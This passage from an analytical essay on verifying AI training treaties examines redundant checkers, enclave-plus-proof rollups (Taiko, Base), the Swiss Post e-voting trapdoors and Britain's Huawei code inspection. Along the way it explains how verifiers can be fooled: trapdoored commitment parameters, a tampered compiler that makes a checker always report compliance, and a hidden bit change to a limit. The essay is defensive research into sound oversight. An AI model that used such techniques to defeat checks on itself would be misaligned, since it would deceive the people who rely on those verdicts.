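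Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. But one bad version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-version average, and any two better versions will usually outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that many versions shared. Two states that each asked an AI system to write a checker could easily end up with the same bug, as happened with the six proof systems, whose separate teams all left values out of a hash.

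### The arithmetic of a common fault

Suppose each of two checkers has a probability of 10^-3 of containing a fault of its own that gives a false pass. If the faults are independent, both checkers fail with probability 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. Now suppose there is also a 10^-4 chance that the specification, which both checkers follow, is wrong. Both fail if the specification is wrong, or if it is right and each checker has its own fault:

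10^-4 + (1 − 10^-4) × 10^-6 ≈ 1.01 × 10^-4

The small chance of a common fault makes a joint failure about a hundred times more likely. Making both checkers ten times more reliable would reduce the probability of a joint failure only to 1.0001 × 10^-4, whereas halving the chance of an error in the specification would almost halve it.

Here 10^-3 must mean the chance that a checker contains a usable flaw. The experiments measured the share of inputs on which a program fails, but that measure doesn't work here because a state that wants a false pass chooses its own inputs, as it could with the overflowing counter. Flaws in the attestation and proof machinery also combine more easily than flaws in the checking programs. A state that can forge both an attestation and a proof can attach any verdict to any records, while two program bugs help it only if the same violating run triggers both.

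Nobody can measure a common-fault probability of 10^-4 with much confidence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that implementations fail independently at the very low failure rates critical systems need. Testing is even less useful against a wrong specification, because testers take the expected answers from that specification.

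One remedy is to duplicate the specification as well. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that wrote two formal specifications independently and checked mathematically that they were consistent before anyone wrote code. Two states could each turn the negotiated text into a formal specification and then compare the two. If one counted a resumed training run as a new run and the other didn't, the comparison would reveal the difference, and the negotiators could settle it. The comparison would still miss a loophole that both sides had overlooked.

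### Blockchains that combine enclaves and proofs

Some blockchains already combine the two kinds of evidence. A *rollup* processes transactions on its own computers and reports the results to Ethereum, where a program holds the users' deposits. That program releases money based on the results it accepts, so accepting a false one can let someone steal deposits.

Taiko, one such rollup, comes closest to requiring both an enclave and a zero-knowledge proof. Under the rule in Taiko's *Proving System*, Ethereum accepts a result only with two valid proofs, at least one of them a zero-knowledge proof. The prover can pair either of two Intel enclaves with either of two zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, or use both zkVMs.

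Taiko adopted this rule on 3 August 2026, according to *Taiko Alethia* on L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups. Before that, two enclave proofs were enough. In June an attacker used forged proofs to take about $1.7 million, and the chain's results stopped advancing for seven and a half days. BlockSec traces the theft to an enclave signing key left in a public code repository and a contract that accepted enclaves in debug mode. The two enclaves ran different software, but Ethereum relied on Intel attestation for both, so a weakness in checking attestations could defeat both. If Taiko had required a zero-knowledge proof at the time, the attacker would also have had to break an unrelated system.

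Taiko has no procedure for settling a disagreement between its two proofs. If either is invalid, Ethereum doesn't accept the result, and withdrawals that depend on it are delayed. In an emergency, four of the five members of a council can replace the contracts immediately.

Letting the prover choose the pair keeps the chain running when one system is down, but it also weakens the check. A forger needs flaws in both systems of only one of the five acceptable pairs. If each system has a 10^-3 chance of a usable flaw, the chance that at least one pair is broken is about 5 × 10^-6, compared with 10^-6 for a fixed pair. A treaty should fix the pair or let the inspecting state choose it.

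Base, a rollup from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, uses the second proof to settle results faster. According to Base's *Proof System*, either kind of proof can settle a result alone after seven days, and the two together settle it in one. During the wait, anyone can recompute the result and use a zero-knowledge proof to overturn a false enclave report. If two zero-knowledge proofs contradict each other, the system automatically disables the zero-knowledge prover. Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026) dates the launch to 28 May.

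The waiting period would be of little use in a treaty. It works for rollups because their transactions are public, so any outsider can check the answer. The inspecting state cannot see the training records, so waiting would not help it detect a false verdict.

### Whether both routes run the same program

Succinct offers an optional check for SP1, *TEE Two-Factor Authentication*, in which the zkVM proves a run of a compiled program and an Amazon enclave executes the same program in SP1's software emulator. The system accepts the proof only if the outputs match. This protects against a missing constraint in the zkVM's circuit, because a dishonest prover cannot make the enclave's honest run give the same false output. It does not protect against a bug in the program itself, such as the overflowing counter.

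Taiko's two enclaves run code derived from different Ethereum programs, one from Geth, which is written in Go, and the other from Reth, which is written in Rust. According to Taiko's *Update on Multi-Proofs*, the program that SP1 proves is also based on Reth. Pairing SP1 with the Geth enclave therefore gives much more protection against programming errors than pairing it with the Reth enclave, but Taiko's rule treats the two pairs as equal.

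Base's enclave runs a different program from the one its zkVM proves. Separate code can catch more errors, but it has to follow the same rules in every detail. In late April, before the launch, Brainiac5 (2026) reported in *zk proof executor derives blobbasefee from base s da footprint header field* that the zkVM's program departed from the chain's rules when it read the blob base fee, so a valid proof could support a false result. Base's rule makes such an error worse, because the zero-knowledge proof can override the enclave even when the enclave is right.

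Two states could use both approaches. If both ran the same compiled program, any disagreement would point to a fault in the machinery or to tampering. Adding a second, separately written program would also catch programming errors, but the two programs would sometimes disagree for innocent reasons. In both missile experiments, mathematically equivalent formulas gave different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The same could happen with a training run just under the limit, so the specification should require whole-number arithmetic and fix every rounding step.

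### Rules for combining two verdicts

When two programs disagree, other systems can fall back on a safe state. Knight and Leveson mention that a Swedish railway control system turned its signals red when its two programs differed, and that the flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected and left the crew to use backup procedures. A treaty has no safe state, because an unjustified accusation and an undetected breach can both destroy the agreement.

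The table applies the same probabilities as before to two errors, passing a violating run and failing an honest one. Each checker makes each error with probability 10^-3, and a common fault makes both checkers wrong with probability 10^-4. The table also assumes that an inspection finds the truth.

| Rule | False pass | False accusation | Honest runs inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | 1.01 × 10^-4 | 2.1 × 10^-3 | None |
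| Either may pass | 2.1 × 10^-3 | 1.01 × 10^-4 | None |
| Disagreement triggers inspection | 1.01 × 10^-4 | 1.01 × 10^-4 | 2.0 × 10^-3 |

Accepting a run if it passes either check is the worst choice for a treaty. A cheating state would need a flaw in only one of them, such as a missing constraint in the circuit or a root seed leaked from a chip, so adding the second check would give it another chance to find one.

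Requiring both checkers to pass prevents this but leads to too many false accusations. With 500 checks a year on honest runs, an honest state would be accused about once a year and could clear its name only by opening its records. Under the inspection rule, the same number of checks would lead to about one needless inspection a year and one false accusation every twenty years. A majority vote among three checkers would do almost as well without inspections, with an error rate of about 1.03 × 10^-4 for both false accusations and missed violations. But a state that lost the vote would probably demand an inspection anyway.

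A state that wanted to see its rival's records could abuse the inspection rule by writing a checker that deliberately failed borderline runs, since each disagreement would give it a reason to inspect. The agreement could limit what an inspection reveals. Base publishes intermediate results within each claim, so a challenger need only disprove one small part. Similarly, each treaty checker could publish a hash of its running total after every log. The hash would include a secret random number so that nobody could guess the total. If the verdicts differed, the two states would find the first log at which the totals diverged, and inspectors would examine only that log and the code that read it.

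The running totals are worth comparing even when both verdicts are "compliant", because two checkers can make different errors and still reach the same verdict. But if the checkers share a fault, the totals match at every step, so comparing them does not reveal it.

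## Outside review of the Swiss internet voting system

Someone who reads the code can still find a fault that two checkers share. In February 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal company, published the code of its new internet voting system, as Swiss law required. Within five weeks outside cryptographers had shown that the system could produce a valid proof of a false election result. The proofs were meant to convince people who did not trust the operator, so Swiss Post was in much the same position as an inspected state.

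### What the proofs had to show

According to SCRT's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (2022), 15 cantons offered internet voting in more than 300 trials between 2004 and early 2019. Four of them used an older Swiss Post system, which was approved for up to half of a canton's voters. To open internet voting to all voters, Swiss Post and its Spanish technology partner, Scytl, had to offer what the rules call complete verifiability. Haines, Lewis and colleagues describe its two parts in *How not to prove your election outcome*.

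*Individual verifiability* lets a voter check that the system recorded her vote correctly. She receives a sheet by post that lists a secret code for each possible answer. After she votes, the servers send back the code for the answer they received. If malicious software on her computer has changed the vote, the code should not match the one on her sheet for the answer she chose.

*Universal verifiability* lets auditors check that the votes counted are the votes cast, without anyone learning who voted for what. The encrypted votes pass through several servers in turn. Each server re-encrypts the votes so that they look different, shuffles them and removes its own layer of encryption. At the end the votes are readable, but nobody can match them to voters. A dishonest server could replace some votes, so each server must supply two zero-knowledge proofs. One shows that it passed on the same votes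 it received, and the other shows that it decrypted them correctly. Under the Swiss rules, the guarantee had to hold as long as at least one component on the server side was honest.

### Parameters that could hide a trapdoor

On 12 March 2019, Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019) that the shuffle proof did not give this guarantee. The three worked at a Canadian non-profit and at universities in Belgium and Australia, and Swiss Post had not hired them.

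To prove its shuffle, a server first commits to the new order of the votes and then answers random questions about it. A commitment to a number a has the form

H^r · G^a

where H and G are public numbers, r is a random value that hides a, and every result is a remainder on division by a very large prime. The server can't later claim that it committed to a different number, provided it doesn't know how G and H are related. Suppose it does know, and G = H^5. A commitment to a = 3 with r = 10 is then

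H^10 · G^3 = H^10 · H^15 = H^25

The same value is also a commitment to 4 with r = 5, because H^5 · H^20 = H^25. Cryptographers call such secret knowledge, here the number 5, a *trapdoor*.

In the Swiss system, each server generated its own H and a list of Gs by raising a known number to random powers. The server therefore held the trapdoor at that moment, and the security of the election depended on it erasing the powers from memory. Auditors saw only numbers that looked random and had no evidence of how the server had produced them.

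With the trapdoor, a server could open one commitment in two ways. It would open the commitment honestly in the part of the proof that checks whether the new order is a genuine reordering, and differently in the part that compares the outgoing votes with the incoming ones. In the reviewers' example, votes for A, A, B and C come out as A, B, B and C, so B wins instead of A. One version of the forgery needed random values from the voters' computers, which malicious software there could supply. Another didn't need those values but worked only with certain election settings. Lewis and colleagues published forged proofs that anyone could run through the verifier, which accepted them. They noted that no change to the audit would have made a manipulation detectable.

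The fix is to derive H and G by hashing a public text, such as the name of the election. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody learns how the numbers are related. The verifier must repeat it too, or a dishonest server could still supply numbers it chose itself.

Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* conceded that someone could have used the flaw to manipulate votes without leaving proof. The company added that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. That was true, but universal verifiability is meant to protect voters from those insiders. Swiss Post also pointed out that nobody had yet used the new system in a real vote. The Swiss Federal Chancellery, which authorises such systems, concluded in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) that the system did not meet the legal requirements.

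### A decryption proof with an incomplete hash

Less than two weeks later, the reviewers also broke the other proof. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) reported that a value was missing from the hash, the same kind of omission that OtterSec later found in six proof systems.

An encrypted vote is a pair of numbers, C0 and C1. To decrypt it, a server with secret key x calculates C0^x and divides C1 by the result. The server must then prove that the number it divided by, D, is C0^x. The hash in the Swiss system's proof covered D and the public key but not C0, so a dishonest server could choose C0 last, and the verifier would accept a wrong number as the decrypted vote.

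The wrong number would almost certainly not be a valid ballot, because the system represents each answer by a small prime and a valid ballot is a product of such primes. A server could not have turned a yes into a no this way, but it could have destroyed votes for a particular party if it also had the random values from those voters' computers. Pereira had co-written a 2012 paper about the effect of the same mistake on another voting system.

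Swiss Post responded that the invalid votes would have shown up during decryption and counting, according to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*. Lewis and colleagues agreed that something would have looked wrong, but the official audit procedure only put invalid ballots in a separate file and confirmed that they were invalid, and the audit would still pass. No one had decided what should happen next. Identifying the dishonest server might have required the servers to hand over their secret keys, which would have put ballot secrecy at some risk.

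Scytl had published a mathematical security proof along with the code, and the reviewers saw no reason to think its reasoning was wrong. But the security proof assumed that the shuffle proof was sound. It also described a decryption proof that appeared to be correct, but the specification and the code used the faulty one. Seven years later, the first machine-checked proofs about Orchard left a similar gap between the model and the code.

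### Mistake or planted weakness

Lewis and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had put the trapdoor there on purpose. The code looked to them like the work of well-intentioned people who did not fully understand a complex protocol. But they pointed out that a saboteur would do best to choose a weakness that could pass for an accident, and concluded, "We simply do not see any evidence either way."

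Later evidence supports the innocent explanation but does not settle the matter. Haines and colleagues examined other code libraries for shuffling votes and found the same kind of unsafe parameters in several, including a student's extension of a Swiss university's library and a research prototype. The developers had no apparent motive to rig anything, and Haines and colleagues stress that the developers understood the issue. If knowledgeable people made this mistake in prototypes, a commercial vendor could plausibly have made it too.

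Swiss Post said that somebody had identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) disputed this, and Lewis (2019) objected that the two companies' accounts seemed to contradict each other and that neither gave a valid explanation. Haines and colleagues later learned from Scytl that the system already contained correct code for generating the parameters but did not use it for this purpose. As far as they know, none of the official auditors noticed this. An overworked programmer could easily have left the repair half finished, but somebody who wanted to keep the weakness while appearing to have fixed it would have left the code in the same state.

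How much a discovered flaw says about intent depends on how often honest developers make the same mistake. Suppose one state thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has planted a flaw in a circuit, and that honest developers leave a serious flaw in 70 percent of new circuits. When its reviewers find a flaw, the probability of sabotage rises only to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.14

If honest developers left a flaw in only 5 percent of circuits, the same discovery would raise the probability of sabotage to 69 percent. Careful development therefore makes a planted flaw look more suspicious, because it leaves fewer honest bugs that the flaw could be mistaken for. The calculation assumes that the planted flaw resembles ordinary ones, as a competent saboteur would ensure.

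Public parameters can hide a weakness even when none of the code is suspicious. Haines and colleagues built election settings in which the primes for two different answers had a secret mathematical relation. If a voter's computer changed her vote, one dishonest server could have used this relation to send her the code she expected. Finding such settings took a few hours on an ordinary laptop. The specification did not require evidence of how officials had chosen the numbers, so a reviewer could have read every line of the program and found nothing wrong.

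Two rival states would do better to agree on rules that don't depend on whether a flaw was deliberate. They could require every fixed number to come from a public calculation that both can repeat, which removes this kind of trapdoor. For other flaws, the agreement could always require a repair and a new check of the old records, so neither state would have to accuse the other of sabotage to get a repair.

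### Who found the flaws

The public intrusion test that Swiss Post ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019 had little to do with these discoveries. Participants tried to break into a copy of the running system for rewards. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) gives the results of the test and of the separate review of the published code.

| | Intrusion test | Reading the source code |
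|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 173 | 84 |
| Reports accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical flaws | 0 | 3 |

About 3,200 people took part in the test, but it was poorly suited to finding flaws of this kind because they could not reach the servers behind the voting website. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 'minor' vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* quotes SCRT as saying that this left very little room for testing whether someone could corrupt votes on the server side. Treaty verification has to guard mainly against insiders, whereas an intrusion test checks whether outsiders can get in.

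To get the official copy of the code, readers had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after the last communication with the owners about it. As worded, each new message from the owners would have restarted the 45 days. Lewis, Pereira and Teague refused to sign. They downloaded a copy that was circulating online, and researchers with official access confirmed that it was genuine. On 22 February Scytl (2019) had dismissed criticism from outside the official channel as based mainly on misunderstandings, and announced that it would answer only comments made through that channel. The reviewers still coordinated with Swiss Post and the Federal Chancellery before publishing, and later thanked Swiss Post for receiving their findings in a civilised way.

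If the reviewers had signed the agreement and waited 45 days, their findings would also have come too late for an election in the Australian state of New South Wales. That election used a Scytl system that shared much of the Swiss code and at least one of its flaws, and the system's own code was not public. The Open Privacy Research Society's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-Voting System* records that officials installed an emergency patch while voting was under way.

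### Suspension, new rules and return to use

The reviewers then found that the incomplete hash affected the older system too. Lewis, Pereira and Teague, in *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome*, showed that a cheating computer could submit a nonsense vote with a false proof that it matched the codes the voter expected. The voter would have received the right codes and believed that her vote had counted. Four cantons had been using the older system since 2016.

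On 29 March Swiss Post withdrew its system from the vote of 19 May. It ruled out any earlier manipulation, because exploiting the flaw would have produced invalid votes, which would always have appeared when officials decrypted the ballot box. This argument holds if somebody checked for unexplained invalid ballots after each count. Zcash's developers could not make the same argument about Orchard, where false payments look like real ones.

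The Federal Chancellery supported the withdrawal and began to review its own approval procedures. It also commissioned outside reviews of the older system, according to its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. Teague and Pereira wrote one, and the Bern group of Rolf Haenni, who had found the trapdoor independently, wrote another. In June the government postponed making internet voting a regular option, and in July Swiss Post took its system out of service. *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*, by Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, reports that Swiss Post bought the rights to the software from Scytl in spring 2020. Swiss Post has developed it independently since.

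Since July 2021 the Swiss Federal Chancellery has itself hired experts from universities and industry to examine the cryptographic protocol, the software, the operations and the system's resistance to intrusion, and it publishes their reports. Its *Examination of systems* also describes the requirement to run a permanent bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. Anyone can now read the code under a code of conduct. Because the regulator hires the examiners, the operator can't leave an awkward component out of their assignment, the way the verifier was left out of the Veil Cash auditors' instructions.

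The examiners have kept finding problems. Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022), in *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, found that the documents had become much clearer, which made it possible to see many older flaws. Haines (2024), in *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3*, described a way to remove whole ballot boxes from the result without detection, which had been possible for several years. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be leaving out training logs without detection.

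Haines also found the auditors' instructions unclear. For example, they did not cover how to confirm that the published result was the one the verifier had checked. Swiss Post replied that the checked result becomes the published one. Haines accepted this but wanted it stated in the specification, and suggested that the verifier display hashes of the result files for auditors to compare. Two states verifying a treaty would need the same safeguard, because a sound proof doesn't help if the verdict negotiators receive comes from a different file.

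By January 2026 the changes in three releases exceeded 100,000 lines. In *Final Report on Releases 1.5.0, 1.5.1, and 1.5.2*, Haines and Pereira (2026) therefore checked only the parts that seemed important, though they judged that the quality was still improving. A rival state could hide a flaw by changing a lot of code at once, so an agreement could limit how much may change between reviews.

The intrusion test now takes place every year. In 2026 Swiss Post received 85 reports, confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs for them (Swiss Post 2026). It also gave 20 selected testers deeper access, which partly addresses the complaint about 2019. None of the six flaws was critical, but one carried a high risk, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). Several cantons use the system again, and in September the federal government authorised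 Neuchâtel to rejoin the trials (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral donne son feu vert aux essais de vote électronique*, 2026). Neuchâtel planned to start with the November vote.

### What two rival states could copy

Two states could publish a checking program as easily as Switzerland published its voting code, because the secrets are in the training records, not the program. They could also publish the circuit, the verifier and all the fixed parameters. They could not publish enclave firmware that belongs to Intel or AMD.

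Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its flaws. Orchard's code was public for four years before Hornby noticed the missing constraint, while three separate groups found the Swiss trapdoor within weeks. The Swiss code drew on an existing community of voting researchers, who knew which mistakes to look for and had a public vote to protect. Haines and colleagues add that without a legal right to study such code and publish the results, the only people with an incentive to look are those who would exploit what they find. A treaty could grant that right to everyone, including researchers in other countries, whom neither state could easily silence. It is uncertain whether enough of them would read a treaty's circuit without pay, so the two states might have to pay some of them and let them choose what to examine.

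Bounties would encourage independent researchers, but not states, to report flaws. Even a few million francs is worth little to a government that has found a way to train a forbidden model undetected. If both states use the same program to check each other, each has a reason to report a flaw that its rival could exploit, but reporting it would mean giving up its own chance to exploit it.

The hardest part of the Swiss arrangement for two rival states to copy is an authority that can stop the system. Swiss Post itself decided to stop its system in March 2019, but by then the Federal Chancellery had already found its new system in breach of the law, and no canton could use any system without federal approval. Rival states have no such office above them, but they could agree on an automatic rule instead. The Lewis team's forged proofs were files that anyone could run through the verifier to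 see it accept a false result. An agreement could suspend reliance on a verifier whenever someone produces such a file and both states confirm that their own copies accept it. This rule would not need a judge, but it would work only for flaws that someone can demonstrate openly. The states would also need another way to check compliance in the meantime, just as Swiss voters could still vote by post or at the ballot box.

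## Britain's inspection of Huawei's source code

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, showed its source code to a few dozen people in the English town of Banbury whom British intelligence had vetted, whereas Swiss Post let anyone read its voting code. The reviewers reported several hundred flaws and other problems in 2018 alone. But for most of a decade they could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in Britain's networks.

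### A centre inside the company it inspected

Huawei became a prominent supplier in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. In 2010 the company and the government agreed on measures to manage the risk to national security, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, but the centre's main duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold, and GCHQ sponsored their clearance applications. The managing director at the time had worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

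The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2019. They read source code, wrote their own tools to search it, and tested equipment on copies of the operators' networks.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee asked for closer supervision, and the government set up the Oversight Board early the next year. A GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, the centre and telephone companies. GCHQ could settle any disagreement, but all the members, including Huawei's representatives, approved the published reports and the criticisms in them. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked only that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and GCHQ reviewed the technical work itself.

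### Matching the source code to the device

A device can't run source code. A compiler and other tools first build it into a *binary*, a file of machine instructions, which is much harder for people to read. A dishonest supplier could give inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from something else. Reading the source therefore proves nothing about the device until the inspectors have linked the two, which takes four steps:

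1. The supplier hands over the complete source code, the build tools and their settings.
2. The inspectors build the program on their own machines.
3. They obtain the binary that the devices run.
4. They compare the two files.

If the files are identical, the inspectors have read the source of the program on the device, but if they differ, the inspectors have learned little, because builds of the same source often differ. Build tools may write the date or a folder name into the binary, or process files in a different order. Some of Huawei's tools optimised code differently depending on the settings of the machine they ran on.

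Someone could hide a deliberate change among such differences. Suppose a treaty's checking program stores its limit of 100,000,000 units as a 32-bit number. Changing a single bit can raise the limit to 2,247,483,648, so the program would pass runs up to about 22 times the real limit. Inspectors who accepted thousands of unexplained differences would probably miss this change.

Under Britain's standard, *binary equivalence*, the rebuilt file could differ from Huawei's official one as long as the inspectors could easily explain every difference. Explaining the differences in every release takes a lot of skilled work. A reproducible build avoids this work by removing the causes of variation. The developers fix the version of every tool, start from a clean machine, process files in a set order and replace the current date with a fixed one. The inspectors then only have to compare two hashes,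 as a state does when it checks an attestation.

### A compiler that adds what nobody wrote

Even if the match is perfect, the inspectors still have to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, using the example of a login program that accepted a secret password. A saboteur could similarly alter a compiler so that whenever it compiles a treaty's checking program, it adds code that always returns "compliant". The alteration wouldn't appear in the checking program's source, but anyone who read the compiler's source could see it.

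Compilers usually compile their own new versions, and the saboteur can use this to hide his tampering. He programs the compiler to also recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiles itself. He builds this compiler once and then restores the original source. Every later version built with the tampered compiler inherits the alterations, although no source code contains them.

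Reproducible builds don't solve this problem. If both states use the tampered compiler, they get the same bad file and their hashes match. The inspectors in Banbury faced the same risk because they needed Huawei's tools to rebuild Huawei's binary, and those tools would have reproduced any code they had inserted in the original.

In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the unrelated one T, and suppose that A's makers built it by compiling its source with A itself. The check works as follows:

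1. Compile A's source with T. The result, X, behaves as A's source prescribes, but its bytes differ from A's because T generated them.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A.

If A contains no hidden additions, A and X behave the same way, so they produce the same file from the same source, and Y matches A bit for bit. If A does contain hidden additions, Y lacks them and the files differ. The method requires deterministic compilation. T can have faults, but it must not contain the same hidden additions.

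Two rival states are well placed to run this check, because each can choose a T that the other had no chance to tamper with. The check won't catch ordinary compiler bugs, which are in the compiler's source and so appear in both files.

### What the board reported each year

| Report | Progress on binary equivalence | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | None achieved | Risks sufficiently reduced |
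| 2018 | One of four pilot products rebuilt | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | No operator able to use that product; checks on the others unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2020 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | Eight builds met the standard during 2020 | Specific faults repaired, no overall improvement in quality |

The board's early reports were too reassuring. The centre first tried to rebuild a Huawei binary in 2011 and failed. *Annual Report 2020* explains that this was because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts of the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to send everything, and the packages it delivered in 2017 all contained more code than before. The inspectors had been reading incomplete source code for about six years. During that time, *Annual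 Report 2016* concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks. *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reached the same conclusion, although the board knew about the missing code by then.

In its *Annual Report 2018* the board lowered its judgement to "limited assurance", because nobody could trace the source code in Banbury to the programs in British networks. Huawei and the centre had rebuilt one pilot product after much work by both. The board expected to extend this to all products by mid-2020.

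The *Annual Report 2019* was much harsher. No operator could install the rebuilt product, because it depended on software versions that British networks did not have. The centre had found out why the builds were not reproducible. Huawei ran them on machines that still held leftovers from earlier work, and used outdated tools, some of which gave different results from the same source. Components with the same version number contained different code. Huawei had rejected a report from the centre that described many of these problems in 2016. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, now thought it better to redesign the whole build process than to keep trying to match individual products.

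By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, but the NCSC doubted that this would last because Huawei was treating each one as a special project for Britain.

### Poor engineering and state interference

A successful match would have shown only that the inspectors had the right source code, and that code was poor. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A later release had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. The inspectors also found widespread misuse of number types, which makes overflows like the one in the hypothetical treaty counter more likely.

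Huawei's coding rules required developers to use safe versions of data-copying functions, which check that the data fit in the space available. In some places, developers had defined a function with a safe-sounding name that just called the unsafe version. A reviewer who trusted the name would have been misled. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

Even so, the NCSC did not believe that the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference", and it repeated this a year later. It attributed them to basic incompetence, and anyone could exploit them, not only China. This judgement is plausible, since a saboteur has no reason to include 70 copies of a library. But it covers only the defects that the inspectors found. They could not rule out code in a shipped binary that was missing from the source. A planted flaw would also have been hard to recognise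 among several hundred accidental ones, for the same reason that it was hard to tell whether the Swiss trapdoor was deliberate.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said that the 2019 report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei 2019). The board had not confirmed this, and could not have without binary equivalence. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, the company also argued that finding the problems showed that the arrangement was working, and the board agreed.

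Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements. The board called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified, and a year later the NCSC still saw no sign of a real transformation. In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes to the network, and Huawei's fix added a command that switched off other protections.

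### The ban and the centre's later years

In January 2020 the government decided to let operators keep using Huawei equipment under restrictions, including continued inspection in Banbury. On 14 July it announced instead that Huawei equipment would have to be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The board's *Annual Report 2021* attributes the change to American sanctions, not to any newly discovered flaw. In May the United States had tightened its rules on products made abroad with American technology. The NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some Huawei products, and advised operators to stop buying them.

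Huawei had already begun to replace American parts in 2019, and the inspectors expected the new hardware to take more work to examine. The knowledge Britain had gained from ten years of inspecting the existing products was of limited help with redesigned ones.

The centre was also on the American sanctions list from 2019, because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, and it had trouble getting some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it to a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly.

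The board published no annual report for nearly two years after its 2021 report, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, which cites a Telegraph story that a minister had decided to withhold the next one. The government has since ended the board's work and replaced it with what it calls stronger governance within the responsible department, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The centre's company still exists, and CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists a routine filing from December 2025.

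### What a treaty would need to change

Huawei submitted to inspection because it wanted to sell equipment and Britain could stop buying, and it inspected nothing British in return. Two rival states would inspect each other, so each would have to grant any access it demanded. Each would also worry about what the other's inspectors did with the flaws they found. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of one serious flaw so that British networks could protect themselves first. This was reasonable for Britain, but GCHQ also gathers foreign intelligence, and a rival state would suspect it of keeping such flaws secret for its own use. The states could reduce this problem by inspecting only the checking program and its tools, which both would hold anyway.

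Huawei's funding doesn't seem to have made the centre's reports lenient, and Ernst & Young never found a major threat to the centre's independence. Still, the centre depended on Huawei in many small ways. Until 2015 Huawei's British managers set the staff's bonuses. In 2020 the hardware for six of the nine requests arrived late, and a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. The two states could avoid this dependence by paying into a joint fund before inspections begin.

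The product also kept changing. In 2019 Britain's four operators used five versions of one 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse different code for each operator. A program that adds up training logs would be far smaller than a base station's software, and the two states could agree to use one version at a time. The program would still need urgent fixes, but a small program with a reproducible build is quick to rebuild and compare.

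Britain asked Huawei to bring its build process under control in 2010, when Huawei equipment was already in British networks, and was still asking nine years later. Two states could avoid this problem by not accepting a program's results until each has built the program itself and the builds match.

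## Jointly built checking devices and the proposals for AI agreements

Huawei wrote its code alone, and Britain inspected it afterwards. In another project, Britain and Norway worked together from the start to design a device for checking nuclear warheads, so that neither had to accept a finished product from the other.

When a state promises to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that a sealed container holds weapon material and not scrap metal. They can't look inside, because they might learn how to build a warhead, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others do that. Inspectors checking secret AI training records would be in a similar position.

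### The British and Norwegian device

Britain and Norway began collaborating in 2007. In *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two governments describe this as the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to work together in this field. Engineers from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and two Norwegian institutes developed an *information barrier*, a device that measures a secret object, such as a warhead, compares the result with an agreed criterion and shows only whether the object passes. A checking program would do the same for training records.

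The teams agreed on one design and built a prototype in each country. In each prototype, a germanium detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays from the container, and software in a box of electronics checked whether those energies matched the declared material. A green light meant the material was there, and a red light meant there was none or too little. The box then deleted its measurements. The engineers used ordinary commercial components and divided the electronics into modules that inspectors could remove and examine.

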